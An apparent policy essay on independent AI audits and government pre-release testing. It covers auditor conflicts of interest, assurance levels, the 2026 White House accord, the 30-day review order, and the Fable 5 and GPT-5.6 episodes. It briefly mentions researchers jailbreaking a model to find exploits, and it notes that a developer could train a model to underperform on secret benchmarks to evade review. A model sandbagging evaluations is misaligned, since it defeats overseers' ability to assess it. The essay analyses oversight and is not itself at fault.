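A factory risks little by letting an outside auditor measure its emissions, but an AI developer may have to show an auditor unreleased models and details of its security. The developer could reasonably refuse an auditor that also works for a rival. A public body could keep a list of vetted auditors, remove those with conflicts of interest before drawing one at random, and let the developer object once, with reasons. If objections were unlimited, the developer could keep rejecting auditors until it got the one it wanted.

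The Gujarat regulator was also willing to punish factories. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the utilities of about 10% of the factories that later submitted audits, so factories had reason to clean up once they expected it to see accurate reports. If poor results in an AI audit lead to no penalty, lost contract or delayed release, making auditors more honest may improve their reports without making any model safer.

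The cost of audits should be the easiest of these problems to solve. Suppose an audit costs $5 million. Anthropic took in that much about every 40 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Developers could pay into a common fund, which would pay whichever auditor the public body chose.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI system, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. For each, the auditor would check whether the company's claims are true, then compare its conduct with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Depending on the audit, the auditor might need to examine the model's internal workings, training records and the company's allocation of computing power, and to interview staff.

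Since an auditor with little access can't conclude much, the proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | What the auditor can assess | Access and time | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system | Mostly information the company supplies, in a limited period | Best current practice; recommended baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company as well | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
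| AAL-3 | The company's systems and processes, with fewer assumptions | Deeper than AAL-2 | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | All of this, and whether the company has seriously deceived the auditor | Continuous verification | Not yet feasible |

METR's two- and three-week tests of OpenAI's models probably belong at or just below AAL-1. Apollo Research's four months inside OpenAI should come closer to AAL-2, although Apollo will examine only part of the company and OpenAI controls some of what Apollo can publish.

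The levels would make it harder for a company to present a narrow test as proof that its whole operation is safe. They also show how much outsiders still have to take on trust. Even in a flawless AAL-1 audit, the company may have misled the auditor, and no method available in January 2026 could rule that out.

A deep audit takes too long to repeat from scratch for every model. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors examine slow-changing matters, such as governance and safety culture, at intervals, with extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident. Software would monitor the parts that change daily. Auditors would list the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse if any of them stopped being true.

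Keeping an audit up to date could save developers a good deal of time, because the auditor would need to check only what a new model had changed and could do part of that during training. But the auditor, not the developer, should decide whether a change is large enough to invalidate an earlier finding.

To protect auditors' independence, the proposal would require them to disclose financial ties, work under standard terms and observe a waiting period when they move between auditing and industry. It also calls for urgent work on reducing their financial dependence on the companies they audit. The Gujarat results suggest that this work deserves the highest priority. Auditors there could already serve one factory only for a limited time and could lose their certification for lying, but false reports were common as long as the factories hired and paid them.

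Several of the proposal's authors work at METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that could get more work if audits became standard. That is a reason to check their claims about the benefits of auditing, although they are fairly open about its costs and the limits of current methods.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a two-page voluntary accord on frontier models. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

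1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, and makes sure that they don't hack other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the teams and auditors, and ensures that the company fixes the problems they identify.

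*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies were already doing some of this or had promised to. The accord allows the steps to be made law later. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described the accord as a start. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety". The New York Times published its report about OpenAI's hurried tests the same day.

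The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed to some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company will form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting to review its compliance.

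The dates are voluntary too, but they make a broken promise much easier to notice. Their order is a problem, though, because a company has to hire its auditor a month before it has to settle the standards that its controls should meet. The board committee may also meet before the auditor has found anything, since the auditor may have had only a month to work.

It is also unclear what the auditor will do. The accord calls for someone to assess the company's controls, while the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* describes the job as "to monitor model safety". A company might argue that testing one model meets that description, even if the evaluator never read a governance record or spoke to the people who run the controls.

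### What the accord leaves open

| Question | Position in December 2026 | A stronger rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects the auditor? | Each company hires its own | A public body assigns one from a vetted list |
| What standard applies? | The company's own minimum standards, due after it hires the auditor | A common standard that exists before the audit starts |
| When must the work end? | No date | A first report by a fixed date, and an update for each major release |
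| What does the public see? | No agreed duty to publish the findings | A summary with the scope, assurance level and main findings |
| What follows a bad finding? | The board committee should make sure the company fixes it | A deadline for repairs, and a delayed release if the risk is serious |

The first answer leaves the auditor in roughly the position of Gujarat's auditors under the old system. The company chooses the auditor and presumably pays it, and there is no sign that anyone will recheck its work. AI auditors may have more to lose if a scandal exposes them, but they have fewer potential clients.

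The accord takes so little of the companies' time that they have hardly any reason to evade it. For the same reason, it may not change many release decisions. A company could meet every deadline, receive a critical report and still launch its next model on schedule. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. This seems too pessimistic about audits, which could give courts and regulators evidence they would otherwise lack, but only if somebody outside the company sees the findings.

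The companies could close some of these gaps without waiting for a law. They could publish their auditors' contracts, agree on a common standard and commit to delaying a release if the auditor finds a serious fault.

Letting the government choose the auditor would reduce commercial pressure but could add political pressure. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. The request gives a developer in dispute with the administration some reason to doubt that the centre would treat it fairly, and gives the public a reason to doubt favourable results for the administration's allies, although it doesn't show that anyone interfered with a test. A body that assigns auditors should therefore have its own budget and leaders with fixed terms.

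### The OpenAI dismissals

An auditor also depends on what employees are willing to tell it. On 9 October 2026, ten days after signing the accord, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

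The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to the manner of communicating with METR, and that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what OpenAI had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. An employee whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still share something the company has good reason to keep secret. Outsiders would need to see the messages and the policies to judge whether the dismissals were fair.

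Regardless of who was right, other employees have reason to say less to the next evaluator if they can't tell what the three did wrong. The evaluator might never find out what it had missed. This is a particular problem for audits at AAL-2 and above, which are supposed to rely less on a company's official statements.

Clear rules would help both sides. Before an audit starts, the developer and auditor could agree on what staff may share freely, what needs permission and how quickly a named person must decide whether to give it. Auditors could interview staff without a manager in the room. The company would have to put its case to an independent director before punishing anyone for talking to an auditor. The board committee required by the accord could take on this role. The company could still dismiss someone who leaked a model's files, but it would be harder to use a vague confidentiality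 rule against an employee who reported a safety problem.

### A checklist for judging independence

Few auditors will do well on every question below. The first four deserve the most weight, because a highly qualified auditor with no financial ties beyond its fee can still have a strong reason to please the developer.

1. **Who chose the auditor?** An outside body is best. If the developer chose, check whether it can replace the auditor after a critical report.
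2. **Who pays, and how much?** The fee should not depend on the result, and it should cover the work. Be wary if one developer provides a large share of the auditor's income.
3. **Who re-checks the work?** Someone should repeat a sample of the findings without warning, and a false report should cost the auditor something.
4. **Can the developer cut off access?** The contract should guarantee access until the work is finished, and the auditor should be free to report any refusal.
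5. **Who wrote the standard?** If the developer did, look for an outside comparison, and check that the standard existed before the audit began.
6. **What did the auditor verify for itself?** The report should separate this from what the auditor accepted on the company's word, and give an assurance level.
7. **Can staff speak freely?** Look for private interviews and written protection for employees who answer questions in good faith.
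8. **Who can change the report?** The developer should be able to correct factual errors and remove real secrets, but not block a conclusion.
9. **What other ties does the auditor have?** These include shares in the developer or a rival, consulting work and staff who recently worked for the company or hope to.
10. **Can politicians influence the auditor?** Check who appoints its leaders, who controls its budget and whether officials see its findings before they are final.

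## Giving government a fixed period to test models before release

A government tester doesn't need the developer to rehire it, so it avoids the main conflict of interest that private auditors face. But a developer can't replace a slow government tester with a faster one, and it may not know when officials will finish or what result would satisfy them. A review window removes part of that uncertainty by limiting the government to a fixed number of days. The United States formally created one in June 2026, but the administration had already intervened in two launches before the window was ready to use.

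### How Executive Order 14409 works

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. It concerns one kind of risk, a model's ability to attack computer systems. Section 3 of the White House text sets out the process:

1. Federal agencies develop a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests of a model's cyber abilities.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
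3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still developing is covered.
4. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The order would not cover a model that was very good at helping people make biological weapons but poor at hacking. It also sets no limit on how long the partners may have exclusive access to the model, and has no rule for what happens if the government is still testing on day 30. In *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, Heath (2026) criticizes the order for relying on broad executive discretion and bypassing ordinary rulemaking.

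The order says that nothing in section 3 authorizes a licensing or preclearance requirement. The administration often cites this clause, and a White House official told Axios that the order bars any mandatory federal licensing of AI models. The clause is narrower than that, because it leaves open whether some other law authorizes such a requirement. Section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers, including the Commerce Department's export controls. It also gives nobody a right to enforce the order in court, so a developer couldn't rely on the order to hold the government to 30 days.

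### How 90 days became 30

Trump had planned to sign an earlier version on 21 May, but the White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, had called Trump that morning. Sacks reportedly passed on industry fears that a voluntary review would become a licensing regime and help China catch up.

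The May draft of the executive order gave the government up to 90 days to test models before release. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR, and the signed order allows 30. Pompilio (2026) notes in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* that the text otherwise barely changed. BGR's Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, thought Sacks had perhaps won the battle over the delay but "lost the war".

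The table shows what was at stake for each side. The second column uses the earlier Anthropic example, in which a new model raises revenue by 10%. The third uses a rate of six model releases in three months, a recent pace that Frazier and Rozenshtein cite from Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute. The average number of models under review is the number of releases per day multiplied by the length of the window in days.

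| Window | Revenue deferred per model | Models under review at once |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | $260 million | 1 |
| 30 days | $550 million | 2 |
| 90 days | $1.7 billion | 6 |

With a 90-day window, a developer that replaces its models as quickly as Anthropic does would always have had one waiting in the queue.

The law firm Jones Walker sees the cut to 30 days as a sign that the administration thought the testing window hurt competitiveness. The firm argues that losing two-thirds of the window would be a real sacrifice if it was useful for safety. The firm is probably right about the motive, but 30 days is still far more than most outside testers get.

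The bargaining is weak evidence of what developers will accept. People who lobby for 14 days may well accept more, and the president chose 30 himself. OpenAI's behaviour a few weeks later is more informative. The company showed GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before launch without complaining publicly, then objected when officials restricted its customers. Developers seem to care less about how long the government has a model than about how much of that time falls after the model is ready to sell.

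### Fable 5, 9 June to 1 July

The dates below come mainly from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* and its later announcement that the model was returning.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Weeks before launch | US and British government testers, private groups and Anthropic's staff attack the model's safeguards for thousands of hours in total |
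| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm in Washington | Anthropic receives the export control order and switches off both models |
| 26 June | The government lets some US organizations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

A report by Amazon researchers triggered the order. They had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. The order gave no details, and Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence. Anthropic later repeated the work with other models, and weaker ones found the same flaws. Every model it tried could produce the exploit, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

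Officials may also have wanted time to strengthen the government's own security. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, which draws on Axios, reports that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. One official said the model had to stay locked down until the government's security was stronger, perhaps within a few weeks.

A government that stops a launch should say whether it did so because a safeguard is faulty or because it needs time to protect its own computers. A developer can repair a faulty safeguard, but it can only wait while the government protects its computers. In Anthropic's case the dates fit both explanations, since the company had a new classifier by the end of June and the executive order had given agencies until 2 July to prioritize their cyber defences.

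Apart from the classifier, Anthropic mostly changed its procedures. It promised the government earlier access to important models and their safeguards, staff to help with the tests and computing power to run them. It also set up a team to watch at all hours for reports of new jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards). According to the Center for AI Safety, a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, recorded Anthropic's agreement to collaborate on future releases and report malicious activity.

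When Anthropic restored access after the 19-day shutdown, it didn't say how much it had lost in sales, but the earlier formula gives a rough estimate. Its later accounts imply revenue of about $127 million a day in the second quarter. If Fable 5 added 10% to that, the shutdown cost about $240 million in sales, or 1.9 days of revenue. Some customers will have used an older Claude model instead, which lowers the loss. Others may have decided that they couldn't depend on a supplier whose best model could suddenly become unavailable.

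Anthropic said on 12 June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a process set by statute that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It also began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would rate a jailbreak by how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on at least the first measure. If both sides had accepted such a scale before June, they could have argued about a score instead of about whether any jailbreak justifies a recall.

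### GPT-5.6, 26 June to 9 July

Fable 5 was still off the market when the Trump administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) and *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) cover the days around the launch.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May to late June | OpenAI previews the model to officials, and Sam Altman discusses it at the White House |
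| 24 June | Altman talks to Lutnick, who wants to be sure that every relevant part of the government has tested and approved the model |
| 25 June | News emerges that two White House offices have asked OpenAI to limit the launch |
| 26 June | OpenAI gives access to about 20 companies approved by the government |
| 7 July | OpenAI announces a public launch after more federal tests and meetings |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases the model to everyone |

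Nobody had reported a jailbreak this time. A source told Axios that the government stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that in tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the strongest version, Sol, found bugs and parts of an attack but didn't assemble a complete attack by itself.

The public launch came 13 days after the limited one, close to the "couple of weeks" Altman had told staff to expect. Under the same 10% assumption, the delay cost OpenAI at most 1.3 days of revenue, and the first 20 customers were presumably paying during part of the delay. OpenAI probably also lost few customers to rivals, because Anthropic's best model was unavailable for the first five of those 13 days.

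The effect of the government's tests is less clear. Altman told CNBC that OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with officials but didn't name any (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*). When Nextgov asked whether the models themselves had changed, OpenAI didn't reply in time for publication (*OpenAI’s advanced GPT-5.6 models to be publicly released*, 2026). OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on launch day, reports that Sol's cyber safeguards block about ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models, but the company may have planned much of that improvement before officials got involved.

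Britain provides the clearest example of a government test improving a model. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested an OpenAI model before release and found universal jailbreaks for cyber tasks "within hours". A universal jailbreak gets a model to comply with a whole class of harmful requests, so it is far more serious than the narrow one that took Fable 5 off the market. OpenAI says it dealt with the problem before the public launch.

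Like Anthropic, OpenAI asked for a repeatable process. Altman said government testing was good as long as it was "understandable, fair and quick", and he expected his next model to go through more smoothly.

The GPT-5.6 intervention was the better of the two. Officials acted before the public launch, so nobody had to withdraw a product that people were using, and OpenAI could still sell to a few customers. The window was hardly predictable, though. OpenAI had thought it might have to stagger the release but hadn't expected the government to approve each customer.

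### Can a developer refuse?

On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the green light. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) also quotes a White House official who rejected the phrase, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model.

This accurately describes the executive order, but a week earlier, when Fable 5 returned, Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it.

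The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the June export order implicitly threatened every other developer, and notes that OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks later. Jones Walker seems to make the opposite complaint, that the framework lacks "the ability to say no", the one feature that separates oversight from observation. Both are right about different parts of the system. The order governing the 30-day test period gives officials no power to stop a launch, even if they find a serious fault, but the Commerce Department can stop it with export controls.

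If Transformer's account is correct, Anthropic is the only developer known to have tested how voluntary the scheme is. It declined to pause, and the government then used a compulsory power. Officials may not have been punishing the refusal, because the Amazon report gave them a separate reason to act. Still, other developers now know that a company can refuse a request and lose its product within days. The scheme is voluntary in law, but a developer with a very capable model would take a large commercial risk by staying out.

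### A framework that few people have read

The order gave agencies until 1 August to finish the benchmark and the voluntary framework. They met the deadline, but the White House didn't publish the result. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reports that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified. The framework is unclassified, but officials have kept it private. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

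On 4 August more than ten companies sent representatives to the White House to go through the framework. 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, published by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, reports that only those present would learn the details. The participants were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle some of those details. The national cyber director, the treasury secretary and the commerce secretary were leading the work jointly. Five Democratic senators had already written to ask which standards the government was using. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, found that the framework was still unpublished on 13 October.

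Keeping the benchmark questions secret makes sense, because a developer could otherwise train a model to do badly on them and escape the review. That reason doesn't apply to the procedure. Publishing who decides, when the 30 days start and how a developer can object would help a company that wasn't at the August meeting plan a launch, and it would not help an attacker.

The secrecy also makes it hard to follow what happened to later models. The Center for AI Safety judged SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, both released the same week as GPT-5.6, to be months behind the leaders. They may have fallen below the threshold, but it is classified, so outsiders can't check. It is also unclear what happened with Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September. The delay to GPT-6.1 Astra later that month, by contrast, began with OpenAI's own researchers.

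The August meeting did establish that the framework applies to closed models, which customers use through the developer's servers. Government advisers told the companies that they would not, for now, seek voluntary tests of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

The exemption for open-weight models is difficult to justify on safety grounds. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 within hours, but a developer can't recall an open-weight model once people have copied it, so testing before release matters more. The exemption makes some sense while open models are clearly weaker than closed ones, but even then the government would do better to apply the same capability threshold to both. Weak open models would fall below the threshold and need no exemption, while strong ones would be reviewed before release, the only time a review could still prevent misuse.

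### British testers and the federal centre

For part of 2026, the White House also limited who else could test American models by asking OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new ones from Britain's institute. That request ended in October. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, cites a Telegraph report that developers could again share models before release without upsetting the administration.

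The jailbreaks that the British testers found in GPT-5.6 suggest that the request could have left such faults undetected. Two institutes that test separately are more likely than one to find a serious fault, and the second need not add any delay if both work at the same time. The US government was understandably worried that a foreign body would learn about new ways to attack American systems before they were repaired. It could have addressed that worry with a short head start for itself and rules on who may see the results. Conner lists sharing with foreign governments among the questions the unpublished framework leaves open, so the October change may not be permanent.

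Britain's institute is also a useful check on CAISI, its American counterpart. CAISI's independence has been in doubt since the administration asked its officials to report informally to the White House. (PBS News gives CAISI's new name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.) If the two institutes tested the same model and reached very different conclusions, the public would have reason to ask why.

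### If testing is unfinished on day 30

Frazier and Rozenshtein doubted that the federal testers had the resources to review every model that might be waiting in a 90-day window. The shorter 30-day window reduces the queue but also gives testers less time for each model. If the centre has enough staff to test two models properly at once, and three developers each submit one in the same month, each model gets about 20 days of work in that window.

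If the government hasn't finished testing when the period ends, a rule could let the developer release the model anyway. This would keep the launch date predictable, as tacit approval does for product trials in the EU. But an overworked agency would then let dangerous models through by default, and a developer could use up part of the testing period by being slow to give the agency a working connection to the model.

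If the developer has to wait for the test results even after 30 days, the limit means very little. An administration could for months hold up a company it disliked by not finishing the tests, without having to claim that the model was dangerous.

A limited extension would avoid the worst problems of both a strict deadline and an open-ended review. The 30-day test period would start only once testers had working access to a near-final model and its safeguards. On day 30, the centre could take up to 14 more days if it explained in writing which test was incomplete or which serious finding it needed to confirm. The developer could sell to vetted partners in the meantime, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6. When the test period ended, the developer could release the model to everyone unless a named official blocked the release with an order that a court could review.

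In the Anthropic example, the extra 14 days would defer at most $260 million. If one launch in four needed the extra days, the average deferral would be about $65 million per launch.

### A fixed window or case-by-case decisions

Case-by-case decisions let officials ignore harmless models and react to dangers that nobody foresaw when writing the rules. A fixed testing period delays every covered model, including those that turn out to be safe.

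The earlier formula can be used to compare what a fixed window and a surprise shutdown cost a developer. Assume again that a new model adds 10% to revenue, and that the window delays sales by only 14 days because the rest of it overlaps with development. The window then costs 1.4 days of revenue at every launch. A surprise shutdown like Fable 5's costs 1.9 days of revenue in lost sales. If it also drives away customers worth 1% of revenue for a year, that adds 3.65 days, for a total of about 5.5. In that case, the window is cheaper for the developer if it lowers the chance of a shutdown by more than 25 percentage points.

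It is doubtful that the current testing window would give developers much certainty. US officials helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, but the government still shut the model down three days after the launch. A review gives a developer little certainty if the result doesn't limit what the government can do afterwards. A better rule would let officials reopen a decision only when they have new evidence, and would require them to show it to the developer.

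Frazier and Rozenshtein warned on 26 May that a government without an orderly process would overreach once a frightening model appeared. The Fable 5 order came 17 days later. Trump had signed the executive order by then, but agencies hadn't yet written the framework, so the episode supports their argument for having a working process ready beforehand. The framework may not have prevented the shutdown, however, because it leaves the export powers unchanged.

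Another risk is political misuse. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but describes how easily a president could abuse the same powers. A president could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out its Democratic counterpart, or hold back one company's model while clearing one from a competitor in which his family had invested. These cases are hypothetical. The real cause for suspicion is that the government was already fighting Anthropic in court over the company's designation as a "supply chain risk" when it restricted the company's models.

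The administration also restricted OpenAI's model, for a similar reason, which is some evidence against a vendetta. OpenAI got much better terms, with a limited launch instead of a shutdown, but unlike Fable 5, GPT-5.6 was not yet public. Without a published standard, nobody outside the government can tell how much of the difference was due to timing.

A fixed testing period makes political interference easier to spot, though officials could still pressure the testers. If most reviews end by day 30 and one company's reviews keep running over, journalists and courts can ask why. If every review had its own timetable, they would have no normal length to compare a delay against.

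### What Congress would have to settle

A president can change or withdraw an executive order at any time, so a developer planning next year's launches needs a statute. Members of both parties reportedly support the FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives. The Center for American Progress describes that bill and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts to deal with some of these problems. The most important details in any such bill are who does the tests, what triggers them, who can block a release and when the duties begin.

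Anthropic wants government bodies to test both models and safeguards. Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, prefers an independent organization, backed by industry and supervised by the federal government, that would verify voluntary safety audits. The White House would have less influence over such an organization, but the companies it checks would have more. Either approach could work if the testing body had a secure budget and leaders whom neither a president nor a developer could easily remove.

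The trigger for testing should be wider than the one in the executive order. Anthropic has offered early access to models that materially advance the frontier in any area relevant to national security, which would cover biology as well as hacking. But the developer would still judge what counts as a material advance. A published list of risk areas, with secret test questions for each, would be harder for developers to avoid. After the Hugging Face breach, a statute should also cover dangerous tests and internal use.

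Anthropic and its critics in Washington have surprisingly similar views on blocking a release. Anthropic supports giving government the power to stop unsafe launches. The Center for American Progress would give the executive branch a temporary power to do so, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional vote to overturn the decision. A time limit is especially valuable here because the government would have to produce its evidence before the limit ran out, and a developer facing a mistaken order would know the longest it could last.

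The start date for federal testing depends partly on what happens to state laws. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wants California, New York, Illinois and other states to pass similar laws, which Congress would then turn into a single national standard. Anthropic opposes overriding the states unless the federal law is at least as strong. If Congress overrides state laws, it should keep the state duties in force until the federal testers are ready to start, or developers will temporarily face neither state duties nor federal testing.

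## How developers have responded to audit and disclosure duties

While Congress considers a federal law, New York City, three states and the EU have adopted audit or disclosure duties for AI. A company can respond to such a duty by making its conduct safer, releasing later, disclosing more, complying only formally, or avoiding the duty. It can also combine these responses, for example by publishing a longer safety report while keeping its riskiest product outside the law's scope.

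| Response | Evidence that would show it | What people may mistake for it |
|---|---|---|
| Safer conduct | An outsider repeats the same check later and finds fewer or less serious faults | A better-written safety report |
| Later release | A dated launch plan from before the test, and a postponed or smaller launch after it | A delay caused by engineering trouble |
| More disclosure | Facts that outsiders couldn't learn before, such as failed tests | The same facts in a new document |
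| Paper compliance | Every required document exists, but an inspection finds that practice hasn't changed | Good practice that had no need to change |
| Avoidance | The company withdraws a product, alters it to escape the law, or claims an exemption that an inspector rejects | A company the law really doesn't cover |

Outsiders can usually see whether a company has disclosed what it should. But a company that has become safer and one that complies only on paper produce the same documents, so someone has to inspect them to tell the difference. Many of the Gujarat factories' audit reports looked fine until other people repeated the measurements. Avoidance is even harder to detect, because a company that decides a law doesn't apply to it usually publishes nothing.

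### New York City's hiring law

The longest record of how companies respond to an AI audit duty comes from Local Law 144, which New York City began enforcing in July 2023. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" to screen candidates must have an independent auditor check it every year for race and gender bias, publish the results and tell applicants about the tool. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

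The audit required by New York City's Local Law 144 compares how often a hiring tool selects people from different groups. If the tool advances 50% of men and 40% of women, the impact ratio for women is 40/50, or 0.8. Under a rule of thumb in US discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a very low ratio and keep using the tool.

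For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 Cornell students looked for the required documents in autumn 2023 as job seekers would. The researchers drew 391 employers at random from a list made up mostly of companies that had hired Cornell graduates. For each employer, a student spent up to 30 minutes searching the company's website and its pages on two job sites. The researchers checked the students' findings, then wrote to employers to ask about any documents the students had missed, and found two more audits this way.

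The study found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Only 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had published an audit.

Nobody knows how many of those 267 employers used a tool that the law covers, so we can't conclude that 95% of them broke the law. The table shows how much the share of covered employers that broke the law depends on how many were covered. It assumes that every employer that published an audit had to, and that the researchers found every published audit.

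| Share of the 267 employers using a covered tool | Employers that had to publish | Share of them that did |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 100% |
| 10% | 27 | 52% |
| 25% | 67 | 21% |
| 50% | 134 | 10% |

Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer broke the law, because the employer may not have been covered by it. The low numbers are therefore weak evidence of lawbreaking, though they strongly suggest that job seekers and researchers learned little from the law.

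### How employers kept their audits private

The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including those of human recruiters. So two employers can use the same software while only one has to publish an audit. Each employer decides whether it is covered, and there was no formal way to challenge that decision.

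Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 had used this freedom, saying the law didn't apply to them. Another had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York but still used them elsewhere. This is the clearest case of avoidance in the study, although it may not have harmed New York applicants. That depends on how fair the company's human recruiters were compared with its software, which nobody measured.

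The published audits also looked suspiciously good, with only nine of their 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study by Groves and colleagues said many tools on the market, possibly most, fall below that line. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then chose not to publish it. Before the students began their search, one employer in the Cornell sample had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups.

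An employer with a bad audit result may well save money by hiding it. At the highest daily rate, fines for a single continuing violation total $547,500 a year. A discrimination case can cost far more, and a published audit could help the other side win it. The law thus makes disclosure most expensive for the employers whose tools most need attention. A safe harbour for employers that publish a bad result and fix the problem would have reduced this effect.

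Even an honest audit can leave out a lot. The city lets auditors omit groups that make up less than 2% of the data, and the published reports omitted 20% of their impact ratios for this reason, mostly those of indigenous groups. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that employers may also exclude some historical data if they disclose doing so. The rules largely let auditors decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

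### The state's audit of the city

The Cornell study began less than four months after enforcement did, so some employers may still have been looking for an auditor. Later evidence suggests that the problem went beyond a slow start. In December 2025, an audit by the New York State Comptroller called the city department's enforcement of the law "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department handled complaints badly and made mistakes when reviewing companies' compliance.

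*NYC Local Law 144* (Langley, 2026) reports that the city reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17. A more careful examiner can therefore resolve some cases that a student or an inexperienced official has to leave open. But the comptroller found that the department had particular trouble catching employers that didn't disclose their use of AI or post an audit, according to a newsletter reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

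Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations. Better complaint handling will help only a little, because applicants rarely know that a tool has screened them. It would probably help more to require every large employer to file a short declaration that lists its hiring software and explains why any unaudited tool falls outside the law. Failing to file would then be a violation, and inspectors could check a sample of the explanations.

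Nobody knows whether Local Law 144 has made hiring software less biased, because missing reports make it impossible to track bias across the market. The law led a few employers to disclose more and created some business for auditors.

### What the frontier laws require

Frontier developers have much less room to decide whether a law covers them. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, determines coverage by the computing power used to train a model. Its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and it is widely known roughly which companies those are.

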